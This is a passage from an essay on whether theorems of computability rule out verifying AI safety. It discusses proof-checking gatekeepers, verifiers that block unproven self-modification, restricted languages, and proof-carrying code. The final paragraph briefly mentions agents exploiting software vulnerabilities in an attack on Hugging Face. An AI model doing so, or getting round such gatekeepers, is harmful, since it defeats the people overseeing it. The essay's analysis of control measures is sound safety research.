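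If T proved the conditional for every φ, it would prove every statement, including "all actions are safe" and "no actions are safe". A consistent agent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that relies on the same theory. It can approve one that uses a weaker theory. For example, an agent that uses T plus the assumption "everything T proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only T. But each generation then has a weaker theory than the one before, so an agent that starts with five such assumptions can approve only five generations this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

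The obstacle arises only when the agent has to trust proofs it has not seen. If the successor presents a proof for each action, the agent or a separate gatekeeper can check it without assuming that everything T proves is true. The agent can also prove a property of the successor's program directly. In the greenhouse example, it could approve a new control rule without knowing how the successor reasons, by showing that the rule keeps the temperature at or below 30 degrees.

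The same two methods weaken Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification. He claims that no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next change will keep it safe. But a system can reject any change without a valid proof of safety. If the specification also prevents changes to the verifier and to the mechanism that blocks rejected changes, each new version will be safe. The system will reject some safe improvements because it has no proof for them, but it does not have to solve the general problem.

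Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system would itself have to be a general AI system, and so would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor that only checks proofs does not have to be a general AI system, because a proof checker of a few hundred lines of code can check proofs from a prover of any ability.

### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems about computability rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every system. Engineers can often do without completeness. Suppose a gatekeeper must accept a set O of useful programs, and P is the set of all safe programs. Pérez-Acle notes that the gatekeeper only has to accept some set A that contains all of O and lies entirely within P:

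O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Deciding membership in A can be easy even when deciding membership in P is impossible. Linux uses a verifier of this kind for eBPF programs, which users can run inside its kernel. The verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. A programmer can often rewrite a rejected program so that the verifier accepts it.

Designers can also restrict the language in which people or AI systems write programs. In Rocq's own language, every function must stop, so the halting problem does not arise for those functions. One limit of such a language is that nobody can use it to write its own interpreter, because a variant of D would turn that interpreter into a contradiction. But the language is powerful enough for large, practical programs, including the verified parts of the CompCert C compiler.

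A third possibility is to limit the inputs or the running time. The proofs about ACAS Xu cover a fixed range of aircraft positions and speeds, and the Ethereum network limits the computation each transaction can use. A limit on running time can be high enough to allow almost any program a company would want to run. Limits on inputs are often more restrictive, because a company cannot control what the public will ask its system.

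Finally, developers can supply a proof with the system, as in proof-carrying code. A developer who designed a program to be safe often knows why it is safe and can put that reason into the proof. This method still excludes safe programs without a known proof, so it also gives up completeness.

Pérez-Acle also advises specification writers to require observable actions when they need evidence that a program has complied. A short record of a run can show that a program published a signed statement before acting, but no finite record can show that it will never open a certain file. This advice helps with audit procedures but not with the most important prohibitions, since a requirement to publish a statement first cannot replace "never release a virus".

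### Whether the escapes leave enough generality

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a narrow AI system, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can be permanently certified as safe. His conclusion depends on defining general intelligence as the ability to run any program and to rewrite oneself without limit. This definition poorly captures what people usually mean by intelligence, because we call people intelligent even though they have finite memories and cannot always tell whether a program will stop.

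We can ask which tasks a restricted system can no longer do, instead of whether it still meets such a definition. A gatekeeper limits what an AI system can do in the world, but not how it reasons. The system can run any program while it works on a problem, provided it stays isolated until the gatekeeper approves its output. It could still design a computer chip or write an operating system, because people can specify much of what the chip or software must do and check a proof that it meets the specification. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that this can work for a large amount of useful software, although Claude could not find a proof for every target. A system that can do such work is intelligent by any ordinary standard.

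The restrictions reduce a system's usefulness much more when it has to act among people. A system that negotiates a contract or looks after a patient would be nearly useless if it needed a proof of safety before every action. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not explain this, because even a verifier that solved the halting problem would still need a definition of harm and a model of the patient. The theorems also do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents exploited ordinary software vulnerabilities.
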